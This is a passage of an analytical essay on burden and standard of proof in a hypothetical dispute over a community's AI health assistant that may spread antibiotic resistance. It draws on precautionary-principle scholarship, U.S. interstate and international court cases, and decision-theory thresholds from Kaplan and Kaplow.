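The community can reply that this argument assumes what the outsiders have to prove, because if the assistant is harmless, the community created no danger. The two conditions in *Telstra* partly answer this objection, because the outsiders must first show a serious and scientifically plausible threat. If they do, the community has certainly created a reasonable worry, and it seems fair to ask the community to help resolve it. It is harder to say whether the community should lose if nobody can resolve the worry.

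Kandala (2024), in *Contemporary International Environmental Law*, lists three usual grounds for placing a burden of proof: who wants to change the status quo, who has better access to information, and who has more resources and power. The first could favour either side in the antibiotics dispute, because the community changed the status quo when it introduced the assistant, but after three years of use the outsiders want to change it. This is an argument for deciding who bears the burden before a system launches, since a community could otherwise improve its legal position by starting early.

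### Holding the information

Judge Christopher Weeramantry made the best-known argument about information in a 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice. New Zealand had sued France in 1973 over atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the Court ended the case in 1974 because France had committed to stopping them. When France planned new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case, but the majority refused because the earlier judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

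Weeramantry observed that the information needed to prove or disprove a danger of radioactive contamination "may largely be in the hands of the party causing or threatening the damage". New Zealand had brought what evidence it could, but France had the actual data. In his view, the precautionary principle existed to meet this difficulty. It gave the Court grounds to consider temporary protection until full scientific evidence refuted New Zealand's claim.

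Weeramantry still required evidence from New Zealand, and he first found that it had made a *prima facie* case, meaning one strong enough to need an answer. New Zealand was also willing to accept a ruling that France must assess the environmental impact before testing. Weeramantry noted that such an assessment would have defeated New Zealand's claim if the tests were as safe as France said.

The argument applies well to the assistant's logs, which the community has and the outsiders need. But it mainly supports a duty to disclose. Once an independent expert has read the logs, the community no longer has much of an advantage. If the evidence is still evenly balanced, Weeramantry's point gives no reason why the community should lose. The International Court has been more cautious than he was. It held in *Pulp Mills* (2010) that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof,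 and in its 2025 climate opinion it treated precaution as a guide to how careful states must be.

AI also differs from nuclear testing in who has the information. France had its own scientists and years of measurements, but a community that downloads an open-weight model may know very little about how the company trained it, and the outsiders' hospitals hold the infection counts. Druzin and colleagues quote a Chinese official who described AI technologies as "uncertain, unexplainable". That is a reason for caution, but it weakens the argument that the community should have to prove safety because it has better information, since nobody has an explanation for the community to hand over.

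### Taking the benefit

Outsiders are exposed to the assistant's risks, but only the community's members get its advice. Kandala argues that people who benefit from a dangerous activity are well placed to judge its advantages and drawbacks, and that society may expect them to pay for assessing its risks. This seems fair for a large community. If a good study costs $400,000, each of 40,000 members pays $10. In a community of 400, each would pay $1,000, and the group might give up its AI even if it were harmless. Requiring communities to pay for such studies would then do more to keep small communities from using AI than to protect outsiders.

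The argument also concerns who should pay for evidence, which is a separate question from who should lose if there is none. A public fund could pay for the study, or the community could pay for an expert both sides trust, without changing who bears the burden of persuasion. Kandala's point about resources counts against the community only when the community is richer than its opponents.

### Damage that nobody can undo

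The best reason to act before the proof is complete is that the damage may be irreversible. The judgment in *Telstra* justifies shifting the burden on the ground that by the time someone proves an activity is harmful, it may be too late or too expensive to change course. During climate negotiations in 1991, Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, said of small island states waiting for conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

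If the regulator restricts the assistant for two years and then finds it harmless, she can lift the restriction, but if she waits and the drug fails, she may never be able to restore the drug's effectiveness. This difference supports a temporary restriction while someone collects evidence. It gives less support to a permanent one, and almost none where the harm stops as soon as the community changes the assistant, as it might with some of the 16 yearly infections.

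Shifting the burden may produce more factual mistakes. *Reversing the burden of proof to give effect to the precautionary principle* (2011) defends the shift in international courts by arguing that finding the true facts is an important aim of a trial but not the only one, and that procedural fairness and protecting health and the environment may sometimes matter more. An opponent could accept this and still ask for fairness to the community, which also has something to lose.

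Kandala reports Jonathan Wiener's objection that shifting the burden of proof replaces "innocent until proven guilty" with "guilty until proven innocent". The comparison with criminal trials is loose. A regulator who orders laboratory tests does not declare anyone guilty, and some laws, such as the European Union's chemicals rules, already require producers to supply safety data before they sell. But Wiener's objection has some force if officials shut down a community's system and treat its members as wrongdoers because they failed to prove it safe.

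### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more damaging objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every option carries some risk, including restricting something, so a principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm forbids everything. In a line that Druzin and colleagues quote, he says the principle threatens to be paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

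The antibiotics example shows how this happens. If the regulator leaves the assistant alone, outsiders may catch resistant infections. If she shuts it down, a member with bacterial pneumonia may get no antibiotics, or may take the wrong ones on a relative's advice. Both dangers are serious and scientifically plausible. Frank Cross, another legal scholar, made a similar point in 1996, when he wrote that the principle's "fatal flaw" is to presume that a measure meant to protect health cannot also damage it. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. The regulator might see the sick outsiders in hospital and never hear about the member who stayed at home.

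Sunstein accepted weak versions of the precautionary principle, and his objection does not apply to the Rio rule, which only removes an excuse for delay and forbids nothing by itself. His objection applies fully to a rule that whoever creates a possible danger must prove safety, if regulators also count as creating dangers. A regulator would then have to prove that her restriction was safe, and she probably could not.

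A community might go further and say that it could lose its way of life for good. It could cite Principle 22 of the Rio Declaration, under which states should recognise and support the identity and culture of indigenous and other local communities. But that principle is about these communities' part in managing the environment. Principle 2 gives states the right to exploit their own resources and also makes them responsible for preventing damage beyond their borders.

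The loss of a culture should count if the community can show that it is likely enough. It would be fair to hold the community to the same standard as the outsiders, which is to show, with more than speculation, that it faces a serious or irreversible loss. A people whose language has twenty elderly speakers might meet that standard if its AI were recording and teaching the language. The self-treatment community would find it harder to meet, since restricting its assistant would leave most of the practice intact.

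### How easy is plausibility to allege?

Shifting the burden of proof to the community is only as fair as the conditions that trigger the shift. The residents in *Telstra* lost because the scientific evidence was against them, but a rich opponent of a small community might find a few scientists to support a carefully worded hypothesis. De Sadeleer's test would accept a minority view, and the community would then have to disprove it.

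Outsiders can make such claims even more easily by citing evidence about AI in general. Druzin and colleagues argue that the alarm of many leading experts is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage from AI. Even if that argument holds for extinction, it should not carry over to a particular community's system. An expert's fear that a future superintelligence will escape human control is not evidence that this assistant spreads resistant bacteria, so the outsiders should have to support at least part of that claim with data.

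Peel criticises the plausibility test for the opposite reason, because she thinks it excludes too much. The precautionary principle arose from harms that conventional science had failed to anticipate, yet under *Telstra* people must bear a risk that scientists do not yet find plausible, however little the activity is worth. She suggests that a local community's judgement that precaution is justified may "have an equal claim to rationality".

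Preston replies by asking what an authority could do about an implausible threat, short of banning everything that anyone claimed was dangerous. His reply is convincing, and it matters even more for a community's AI than for a phone company's antennas. If public fear were enough to shift the burden, unpopular groups would have to prove their innocence more often than popular ones. The city of Hialeah, for example, could have said that its residents sincerely feared animal sacrifice. Peel's point does show that the plausibility test has a drawback, since some harms will occur before any scientist has a good theory of them.

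### Gardiner's and Steel's replies to Sunstein

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to keep the precautionary principle from ruling out every action by narrowing it. He starts from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following John Rawls, he defends the rule only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes if they chose another option. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

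The 16 yearly infections probably fail these conditions. They are a real harm but hardly a catastrophe, and the regulator has at least rough figures to work with. The case of the last-resort drug comes closer, because the 33% estimate rested on invented probabilities for each step and a real regulator might have nothing better. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because the outsiders care little about what the assistant offers but the community's members may care a great deal. Gardiner's principle therefore supports measures that burden the members little, such as laboratory tests, much more strongly than it supports shutting the assistant down. If both the drug and the community's way of life were realistically at stake, every option might have an unacceptable outcome, and the principle would not help the regulator choose between them. Gardiner can accept this limitation, since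 he offers a core principle and not a rule for every case.

Daniel Steel's reply, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), covers more cases. He treats the principle as a template with three adjustable parts: how serious the harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and what precaution follows. He then adds two requirements. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution not also count against it. *Efficiency* requires the authority to choose the least costly precaution that meets the consistency requirement.

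Suppose the regulator adopts the precautionary rule "prevent any activity that could plausibly cause serious illness". The rule counts against the assistant, but also against closing it, because members with pneumonia could plausibly go untreated. A ban would therefore be inconsistent with the rule. Requiring a laboratory test may be consistent with it, provided that the assistant still sends urgent cases straight to a doctor. Sunstein's objection would then rule out some precautions but not all.

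Steel's consistency requirement means that the regulator must apply the same standard of evidence to the side effects of a restriction as to the harm it is meant to prevent. So if outsiders can justify a ban just by showing that the assistant poses a scientifically plausible threat, the community can block it by showing that the ban does too, without having to prove that the assistant is safe.

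## What have courts required when one self-governing body accuses another?

In most of the disputes so far, a government or court had clear authority over the people it judged. A community that sets its own AI's values may instead claim to be a self-governing body whose decisions deserve some deference. The nearest precedents are disputes between American states, or between countries, in which one side accuses the other of sending pollution or disease across a border or taking its water. Courts in these cases have often required stronger proof from the accuser than they would from a private person.

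### Chicago's sewage

In January 1900 Chicago opened a canal that sent its sewage down the Illinois River and into the Mississippi, 43 miles above St. Louis. Missouri sued to stop the discharge, blaming the sewage for typhoid fever in St. Louis. The resulting U.S. Supreme Court case, *Missouri v. Illinois* (1906), is probably the closest old parallel to the antibiotics dispute. In both, a germ passes unseen from one population to another, it could have come from several sources, and the accusers rely heavily on a rising number of cases.

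Writing for the court, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes said that the claim would almost certainly have failed fifty years earlier, because nobody could see or smell any new pollution. The Illinois River had even become cleaner, since the canal diluted each part of sewage with about nine parts of lake water, and edible fish had returned. The two sides seemed to agree that this cleaner water made typhoid more dangerous downstream, because the bacteria that destroy typhoid germs flourish in stagnant pools.

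St. Louis recorded 131 typhoid deaths in 1899, then 154, 181, 216 and 281 in the four years after the canal opened. Typhoid comes in outbreaks, so chance could not be ruled out, as it could have been if the deaths were independent of one another. The city's deaths had also jumped from 165 in 1891 to 441 in 1892, long before the canal opened. The size of the increase depended on the years chosen for comparison. Deaths in the four canal years averaged 208 a year, 82% above the average for the previous four years but only 23% above the average for the previous ten. Holmes thought these figures alone gave very little ground for blaming Chicago.

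Missouri also pointed out that typhoid had not risen in the same way along the Missouri River or the rest of the Mississippi. Illinois replied that if the sewage were the cause, typhoid should have risen more along the Illinois River, where people lived much closer to the sewage.

Missouri also had to show that typhoid germs could survive a journey of 357 miles. On 6 November its experts emptied 107 barrels of *Bacillus prodigiosus*, a bacterium almost unknown in those rivers, into the canal near its starting point. On 4 December they found one of the bacteria at the St. Louis water intake, and over the next three days they found two more there and two at the mouth of the Illinois River. Missouri could cite these five as evidence that some had got through, but the barrels were said to contain a billion bacteria per cubic centimetre, so Illinois could reply that practically none had.

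Illinois's experts hung porous sacs of live typhoid germs in the Illinois River and concluded that the germs survived only three or four days. Tests with floats suggested that the water took 8 to 18.5 days to reach St. Louis. Missouri's experts thought the germs could stay dangerous for 25 days or more. Critics of the sac experiment said the germs might have been weak to begin with or might have escaped, but Holmes held that the experiment raised "at least a serious doubt".

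The outsiders in the antibiotics example are better placed on this last point, since nobody doubts that resistant bacteria can pass from a member to a neighbour. But their count is weaker than Missouri's, because they have one year of data and a 20% rise.

### Why Holmes asked for full proof

Holmes wrote that a case should be "of serious magnitude, clearly and fully proved" before the Court intervened. His main reason was that no legislature had made a rule for the dispute. Congress had not forbidden the canal, and Illinois had authorised it by statute. The Court would therefore have had to invent the law it applied, and only the Court itself, a constitutional amendment or perhaps an agreement between the states with Congress's approval could have changed that law. Holmes did not want to settle in one case whether America's great rivers should be sewers or be kept pure.

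He also thought a state's official decision deserved more respect than a private person's. A nuisance that would justify an order against a neighbour would not always justify one against a state. He compared the case to one country poisoning a river like the Danube, which might give another country downstream a reason for war.

Missouri's case was weaker because its own towns discharged sewage into the same rivers, some of them upstream of the St. Louis intake. Holmes said this entitled Illinois to demand "the strictest proof" that Missouri had not caused the typhoid itself. St. Louis needed to filter its water anyway because of Missouri's sewage, and a filter would also stop Chicago's germs.

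The community could make the same reply to a neighbouring town whose public clinics hand out antibiotics freely, but it is much less convincing as a reply to the patients. Missouri could have stopped its towns from using the river as a sewer and chose not to, whereas a patient with a resistant infection does not control what her neighbours' doctors prescribe.

### Coming back with better evidence

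The Court dismissed Missouri's claim "without prejudice", so Missouri could sue again if it found better evidence, though people in St. Louis had to keep drinking the water in the meantime. Being able to sue again matters a great deal when a harm is diffuse. The outsiders' hospital counts would be far more informative after three years than after one, so a final ruling after the first year could make a missed harm permanent. But without a final ruling, the community could never be sure the dispute was over.

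In 1904 Georgia sued over fumes from copper works just across the Tennessee border. The companies agreed to stop roasting ore in open heaps, and the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the suit without prejudice. The companies then built tall chimneys, which Georgia said carried the gas further than ever. Georgia sued again, and in *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1907) Justice Holmes wrote for the Court that the state was entitled to an order against the fumes.

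Georgia's evidence was much simpler than Missouri's. Nobody denied that the works produced large amounts of sulphur dioxide, and the companies could not seriously deny that the wind carried it over large areas of Georgia. Holmes found in a few lines, "by a preponderance of evidence", that the fumes were damaging forests and other plants on a considerable scale.

That phrase is hard to reconcile with "clearly and fully proved", which Holmes had written a year earlier, and he did not explain the difference in his opinion. He may not have meant to set a separate standard, since he said that Georgia's case met the requirements of *Missouri v. Illinois*. Or he may have required less proof because Georgia was suing two companies rather than a state acting under its own law.

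In the Georgia case, respect for self-government helped the accuser. The companies argued that an order would ruin the towns that had grown up around the works. Holmes answered that a state has "the last word" on whether its people breathe pure air, and that the Court was less free to weigh the companies' losses against Georgia's than it would be in a private dispute. The first Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result but rejected special treatment for states. He thought Georgia should win because it had proved its case, as a private party would have to.

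### A sewer that did not yet exist

The U.S. Supreme Court first used the words "clear and convincing evidence" in this line of cases in *New York v. New Jersey* (1921), which concerned a harm that had not yet happened. New Jersey planned a sewer for about 700,000 people that would empty into New York Bay, and New York sued in 1908 to prevent it. Citing *Missouri v. Illinois*, the Court said that New York's burden was "much greater" than a private claimant's. New York had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the threatened injury was serious.

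The experts agreed that dissolved oxygen was the best measure of pollution, and that the bay would smell if the oxygen level fell too low. Their estimates of that threshold ranged from 25% to 50% of the maximum the water could hold. Nobody had tried the planned treatment under similar conditions, so they had no experience to show which estimate was right.

The Court partly tested the predictions of New York's experts about the new sewer against the effects of New York's own sewage. Between 1906 and 1919, New York City and its suburbs grew by more than 100,000 people a year, and their sewage went untreated into the surrounding water. That growth added more people than lived in the whole New Jersey district. If the experts were right, the bay should already have been in an obviously bad state by 1919, yet competent scientists still disagreed about its condition.

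New York lost but still had some protection. The federal government had joined the case, then withdrawn in 1910 after New Jersey's sewerage commissioners promised to screen the sewage, let the solids settle and release the rest through 150 outlets at least forty feet down. The commissioners also guaranteed no smell, no visible particles and no injury to public health. Federal inspectors could check the works at any time, and the government could stop the discharge if the works did not meet the guarantees. The Court again dismissed the claim without prejudice, so New York could sue again if the sewer did enough damage once it was operating. It added that the two states would be more likely to find a wise solution through joint study and compromise than in any court.

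A regulator could handle the worry about the last-resort drug similarly. She could decline to shut down the assistant on a disputed forecast, but hold the community to a promise about how often the assistant recommends antibiotics and let inspectors read the logs. But this arrangement depends on damage showing early and being reversible. People can notice a bay's smell early, but resistance to the drug may spread before there is a clear sign of it.

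### When proof of injury moves the burden

The Vermejo River rises in Colorado and flows into New Mexico, where farms and companies were already using all of its water. In the 1970s a Colorado steel company wanted to divert some of it. In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court considered the dispute between the two states and set out the burden of proof in two stages. The state that opposes a diversion must first prove that it would suffer real or substantial injury. New Mexico did so easily, because its users would lose any water that Colorado took. The burden then moved to Colorado, which had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the diversion was justified. It could do this by proving that New Mexico could make up the loss through reasonable conservation, or that Colorado's benefit would substantially outweigh the harm.

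Colorado failed to meet its burden of proof when the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1984. The Court noted that after nine years, neither Colorado nor the company had settled on a long-term use for the water, while New Mexico had at least commissioned a study of the economic damage. It reasoned that the harm from disrupting an established use is usually certain and immediate, while the benefits of a new one may be speculative and remote. The state proposing the change should therefore bear most of the risk of a mistaken decision, including the risk from missing information.

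In the antibiotics example, the assistant would be the new use. Once the outsiders had proved that it raised infections, the community would have to show that its benefits were much greater than the harm, or that the outsiders could avoid the infections by reasonable means such as better hospital hygiene. This approach is much less useful to the outsiders than the *Telstra* test, which shifts the burden once there is a serious and plausible threat. They would first have to prove their injury, which the community disputes, whereas New Mexico could prove its injury by subtraction.

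Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in 1984, thought the majority had been too lenient with New Mexico. The state had no official in charge of measuring use on the Vermejo, had installed no gauges at the state line, and relied mostly on farmers to complain about one another. Colorado argued that a state should not benefit from its own poor records, and Stevens agreed. The majority accepted the general principle that lax administration cannot establish a claim to water, but held that Colorado still had to identify specific savings. In the antibiotics dispute, the same principle would count against a community that kept no logs and then argued that nobody could prove what its assistant had recommended.

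### A collapse with several possible causes

In *Florida v. Georgia* (2021), the Supreme Court applied the higher standard to a harm with several possible causes. Florida's oyster fishery in Apalachicola Bay had collapsed in 2012. Florida said that Georgia had taken too much water from the rivers that feed the bay, making the bay saltier and letting oyster predators thrive. Georgia blamed other causes, including Florida's own overharvesting. As with Missouri's sewage, the claimant's own conduct was a possible cause of the harm. The Court ruled unanimously that Florida had not shown by clear and convincing evidence that Georgia's water use caused the collapse.

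It is hard to find a case in this line in which the higher standard clearly changed the result. Holmes thought that Missouri's proof fell far below its allegations, so Missouri would probably have lost under the ordinary standard as well. In *New York v. New Jersey* the Court thought the probabilities were "greatly in favor" of the view that the treatment would work. The official who heard the evidence about the Vermejo River recommended that Colorado get some water, but according to Stevens that official had also applied the higher standard, and the majority only read the evidence differently. These cases show that courts say claims against self-governing bodies require stronger proof, but they give much less evidence of what courts do when the accuser's proof meets the ordinary standard but not the higher one.

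### Disputes between countries

The *Trail Smelter* award of 1941 applied a similar rule in international law, after fumes from a Canadian smelter had drifted into the United States. The arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another "when the case is of serious consequence" and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The Supreme Court had imposed almost the same two conditions on New York twenty years earlier.

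In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice about pulp mills on the Uruguayan side of a shared river. It argued that a precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof, or at least that the river treaty placed the burden equally on both countries. The Court rejected both arguments and held that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, including the defending state. But it added that the defending state should cooperate by providing any evidence it has that could help settle the dispute. Under these rules, the community would have to hand over its logs and prove any claim of its own, for instance that careless doctors caused the extra infections. The outsiders would still lose if the evidence on their claim were evenly balanced.

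### Climate change and the state that stays outside

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) deals with cumulative harm on a global scale. It is an advisory opinion, so it does not bind states as a judgment does. The Court found that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate even though no single activity causes it. The duty can cover an activity whose own effect on the environment is insignificant, even if each state's share of the damage is hard to identify. On this reasoning, the community could not escape responsibility by saying that resistance to the last-resort drug has thousands of causes.

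The opinion also separates breach of duty from causation, which outsiders tend to confuse. A state breaches its duty if it fails to take proper care, even if no one can trace a particular injury to that failure. Causation matters only when another state asks for reparation, such as compensation. Some governments argued that causation was impossible to establish for climate change, and others that the Court should presume it. The Court accepted neither view. A claimant must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage it suffered. The Court thought this test flexible enough for climate cases, although the link is more tenuous than for local pollution.

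This distinction would help the outsiders considerably. They might be able to prove from the logs that the community never checked whether its assistant recommended antibiotics too often, and ask for an order that it start checking. They would need to prove that the assistant caused 16 infections only if they also wanted money. The Court says the required care depends on the risk and on a state's resources. It expects states to look for the scientific information they need, but makes some allowance for those that lack the resources to do so. A community of 400 could ask for the same allowance.

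Dividing responsibility for the harm among communities would be harder than dividing responsibility for climate harm among states. The Court noted that scientists can work out each state's total contribution to global emissions, partly because the main climate treaty requires states to report what they emit. Nobody keeps comparable records of the antibiotics that each community's AI recommends.

One passage does put a burden on the accused, in the case of states that have not joined all three main climate treaties. General international law still binds these states. One that cooperates with the treaty members in an equivalent way may sometimes count as having met its duties under that law, but one that does not cooperate has "the full burden of demonstrating that its policies and practices are in conformity" with those duties. If a state has joined the treaties, complying with them fully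 and in good faith suggests that it has substantially done what general law requires.

Suppose most communities with health assistants agreed on common limits and published their figures. A regulator could treat the members of such a scheme as probably careful, and make a community that refused to join or do anything equivalent prove that it was careful too. The passage is about a state's *policies and practices*, not whether it caused damage. This burden would be much lighter than the one discussed in the previous section, because a community can document how it tests its assistant far more easily than it can prove from hospital counts that the assistant had no effect.

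In the passage, the burden arises because the state already owes duties to everyone else, not because staying out of an agreement is itself suspicious. A community that declined to join a voluntary scheme would need to owe some similar duty before a regulator could demand proof of compliance. The passage does not specify a standard of proof.

### Is a community like a state?

The argument for raising the standard is that outsiders should be slow to override a decision a group has made for itself. Whether these cases support it for a community's AI depends on why the courts were cautious. Holmes was cautious in large part because there was no common lawmaker, but a community usually lives under one. If its national legislature has passed a statute on health assistants, the regulator who applies it does not have to invent the law. She can also change her order the next year, while the Supreme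 Court could not easily change a rule about rivers.

States are legal equals with territory and the power to make treaties or agreements with one another. Most communities have none of these things, and their members and the outsiders are what Holmes, in the Georgia case, called "two subjects of a single political power". In law, a congregation or patients' association that runs an AI looks more like the copper companies than like Illinois. Holmes let Georgia win against those companies on a preponderance of the evidence, even though whole towns depended on the companies.

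The comparison with American states suits some communities better than others. An Indigenous nation with recognised powers of government, or an autonomous region that makes its own health law, is fairly close to a state because it has institutions that can weigh the risk to neighbours and negotiate with them. If three people on a council set the assistant's values and most members never heard about it, there is little self-government for a court to respect. The comparison also works well for two communities that both run lax assistants and accuse each other, and it would be fair to hold each to the standard it sets for itself.

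A regulator may be prejudiced against the community, whereas the Supreme Court had no obvious reason to prefer Missouri to Illinois. But prejudice is as much a reason to protect unpopular individuals as to protect self-governing groups.

The outsiders may govern themselves too. If their town has voted to limit antibiotics to keep the drugs working, the assistant undermines that decision, much as the fumes undermined Georgia's control over its own air. Respect for self-government then supports both sides, so it cannot by itself explain why the accuser should need the stronger proof. Holmes also pointed out that when the states joined the Union, they gave up using force against each other's nuisances but did not agree "to submit to whatever might be done". The outsiders are in the same position, since the law forbids them to break in and switch the assistant off. If a court then sets a standard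 that no claim of diffuse harm can meet, they have given up self-help without gaining a legal remedy.

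## How strong should the proof be?

Holmes asked for stronger proof against Illinois partly because Illinois was a state. Another way to choose a standard is to ask how much harm each kind of mistake would do, whoever the parties are. The legal scholar John Kaplan expressed this approach as a formula in his 1968 article *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*, and Justice Harlan took the same approach in *Winship* in 1970.

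### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the regulator's probability that the assistant causes harm, R the cost of a wrongful restriction and M the cost of a missed harm. If she restricts the assistant, she makes a mistake only if it is harmless, so her expected cost of error is (1 − p) × R. If she leaves it alone, she makes a mistake only if it is harmful, and the expected cost is p × M. She should restrict it when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × R, which rearranges to:

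p > R / (R + M)

Kaplan wrote mainly about trials. In his version, R is the "disutility" of convicting an innocent person and M is the disutility of acquitting a guilty one, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*.

If a wrongful restriction and a missed harm are equally bad, the regulator should act when the probability of harm is above 50%, which is the preponderance standard. If a wrongful restriction is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. If a missed harm is nine times as bad, it falls to 10%.

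How strong the proof should be depends on the ratio between the cost of wrongly finding harm and the cost of wrongly finding none. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change the balance, so high stakes alone don't call for stronger proof, though people often say they do. A community that says its way of life is at stake has therefore not yet given a reason for a higher standard, because the outsiders may have just as much to lose.

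The formula also shows how bad each standard of proof makes a wrongful restriction compared with a missed harm. If outsiders must prove harm by clear and convincing evidence, and that means 75%, one wrongful restriction counts as much as three missed harms. If the community must prove its AI harmless to the same standard, the regulator restricts it whenever the probability of harm is above 25%, and one missed harm counts as much as three wrongful restrictions. Proof of harm beyond reasonable doubt, at roughly 95%, would make a wrongful restriction 19 times as bad as a missed harm. A legislator should adopt that standard only if willing to defend that ratio in public.

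Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that people had greatly exaggerated how useful mathematical methods are in law, both for conducting trials and for designing procedures, and that these methods conflict with other important values. The antibiotics case shows one reason to doubt them, since no market sets the relative value of a cherished practice and an avoided infection. But a regulator who refuses to compare the two still has to decide how probable harm must be before acting, and that decision implies a relative value.

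### The remedy changes the threshold

If each resistant infection costs $60,000, as before, the 16 extra infections cost $960,000 a year. Losing the assistant would cost each of the 40,000 members the equivalent of $12 a year, or $480,000 in all. That is R, the cost of shutting down a harmless assistant. Shutting down a harmful one would prevent $960,000 of illness but still cost the members $480,000, so M, the net cost of leaving it running, is also $480,000. Because R and M are equal, the threshold is 50%.

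If each member would lose $18 instead, R rises to $720,000, M falls to $240,000, and the threshold becomes 75%. If each would lose more than $24, the regulator should not shut the assistant down, even if she is certain that it makes 16 people ill every year.

The outsiders will find that last result outrageous. They can ask why the members' benefit from a harmful assistant should count against the people it injures. If the regulator leaves that benefit out, M goes back up to $960,000, and at $12 a member the threshold drops from 50% to 33%. Kaplow counts such benefits. Holmes was much less willing to do so when the copper companies raised their losses in defending against Georgia's suit. Hospital counts can't settle this disagreement, and the regulator has to decide whether to include the members' benefit before she can calculate a threshold.

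Milder orders cost members less, though they may also prevent less illness. The table counts members' benefits as Kaplow does and uses invented figures.

| Order | Cost to members per year | Infections prevented if the assistant is harmful | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the assistant down | $480,000 | 16 | 50% |
| Make it suggest a laboratory test before antibiotics | $60,000 | 10 | 10% |
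| Publish its logs without names | $12,000 | 5 | 4% |

Publishing logs prevents no infections by itself, so for the last row we assume that publication would lead the community to correct whatever causes five of them. The harm to members includes some loss of privacy, and it would be greater if neighbours could work out who had asked what.

Even when the probability is above the threshold for a shutdown, another restriction may be better. At 60%, the expected net benefit is $96,000 for the shutdown and $300,000 for the laboratory-test order. With these figures, the laboratory-test order is better at every probability because members keep most of what they value. The proof needed to restrict the AI therefore depends on the restriction.

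Existing law is less flexible. Lewis Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the International Criminal Court decides guilt for war crimes by the same standard that a local court uses for petty theft. Fixed standards have some merit, because a regulator who is free to set R and thinks self-treatment is foolish will set it close to zero, and then almost any evidence will justify a shutdown. Kaplan himself did not want jurors to weigh everything relevant. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, he approved of hiding a defendant's criminal record from them but argued that they should know about mandatory sentences, which looks inconsistent. As a reasonable compromise, the legislature could set a standard for each type of order in advance, so that officials judge only the probability.

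### How the Supreme Court weighed the mistakes in *Addington*

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned much as Kaplan had. It refused to make Frank Addington bear an equal share of the risk of error because his possible injury was "significantly greater than any possible harm to the state". In Kaplan's terms, R is larger than M, so the threshold must be above 50%.

The Court then gave two reasons for setting the threshold lower than in a criminal trial. First, wrongful confinement in a hospital is less likely to last than a wrongful conviction, because doctors keep reviewing the patient's condition and his family and friends may also get a mistake corrected. This lowers R. Second, a man who needs treatment remains ill if he is released, so the mistake does not simply benefit him as a wrongful acquittal benefits a criminal. This raises M. The Court put no numbers on either.

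The point about correcting mistakes helps the outsiders, because a regulator can lift an order against the assistant but cannot undo an infection. The community can cite another passage, in which the Court worried that a jury might confine someone for a few instances of unusual behaviour, and thought a higher standard would impress on the jury how serious the decision was. A regulator who finds self-treatment strange might need the same reminder.

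The Court's comparison, however, overlooks Addington's mother, the person most likely to be hurt if Texas wrongly released him. The police had arrested him on a charge of threatening her, and she had asked for his commitment. Her injury could have been as grave as his confinement. The opinion does mention the state's power to protect the community from dangerous people, but it weighs Addington's loss against harm to *the state*. A court that compared the self-treatment community's loss with "harm to the public health system" would overlook the 16 patients in the same way.

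### Kaplow's challenge

Kaplan's formula is for deciding what to do about an assistant, taking the assistant as given. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard professor of law and economics, objects that people decide how to behave before any hearing, partly by guessing how a hearing would go. If courts accept weaker evidence, they deter more harmful conduct but also discourage more harmless conduct, which he calls *chilling*. The standard is best when relaxing it slightly would gain as much from deterrence as it would lose from chilling.

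Courts should demand very strong evidence if many harmless people would be put off, and the harmful ones do little damage and would carry on regardless. Weak evidence should be enough if the harm is extreme and easily deterred, and hardly anyone harmless would be put off. The probability that the defendant caused harm plays no direct part in that calculation. Kaplow finds almost no overlap between the factors that determine the best standard and those that determine whether a case meets the preponderance standard.

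One of his surprising results is that demanding stronger evidence can increase the number of harmless people who are punished. Suppose 100 communities could each build a harmless AI, ten others could each build a harmful one, and a court fines a community $1 million if it finds harm. The ten that could build a harmful AI value it at $700,000 each and build it whether the court requires weak or strong evidence. If weak evidence is enough, a community with a harmless AI has a 20% chance of a wrongful fine, so its expected fine is $200,000. Only ten of the 100 communities value a harmless AI at more than that, so ten build one and, on average, two are wrongly fined. If the court requires strong evidence, the chance falls to 10% and the expected fine to $100,000. Another 70 communities, which value a harmless AI at $150,000 each, now build one too, and on average eight of the 80 are wrongly fined.

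| | Weak evidence is enough | Strong evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless AIs built | 10 | 80 |
| Harmless AIs fined | 2 (20%) | 8 (10%) |
| Harmful AIs built | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful AIs fined | 6 (60%) | 5 (50%) |

Under the stricter standard, a harmless community that builds an AI is less likely to be wrongly fined. But more harmless communities build one, so four times as many are wrongly fined, and the harmless share of all fined communities rises from 25% to about 62%. The reform still lets 70 more communities have an AI, worth $10.5 million to them altogether, without adding any harmful AIs. Someone who judged the courts only by their mistakes would miss this benefit and think the reform had failed.

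A court's good record can be just as misleading. Kaplow imagines police who ticket parked cars at random and a court that upholds half of the tickets by tossing a coin. Paying the meter doesn't change a driver's chance of being punished, so nobody pays. The court therefore never punishes an innocent driver.

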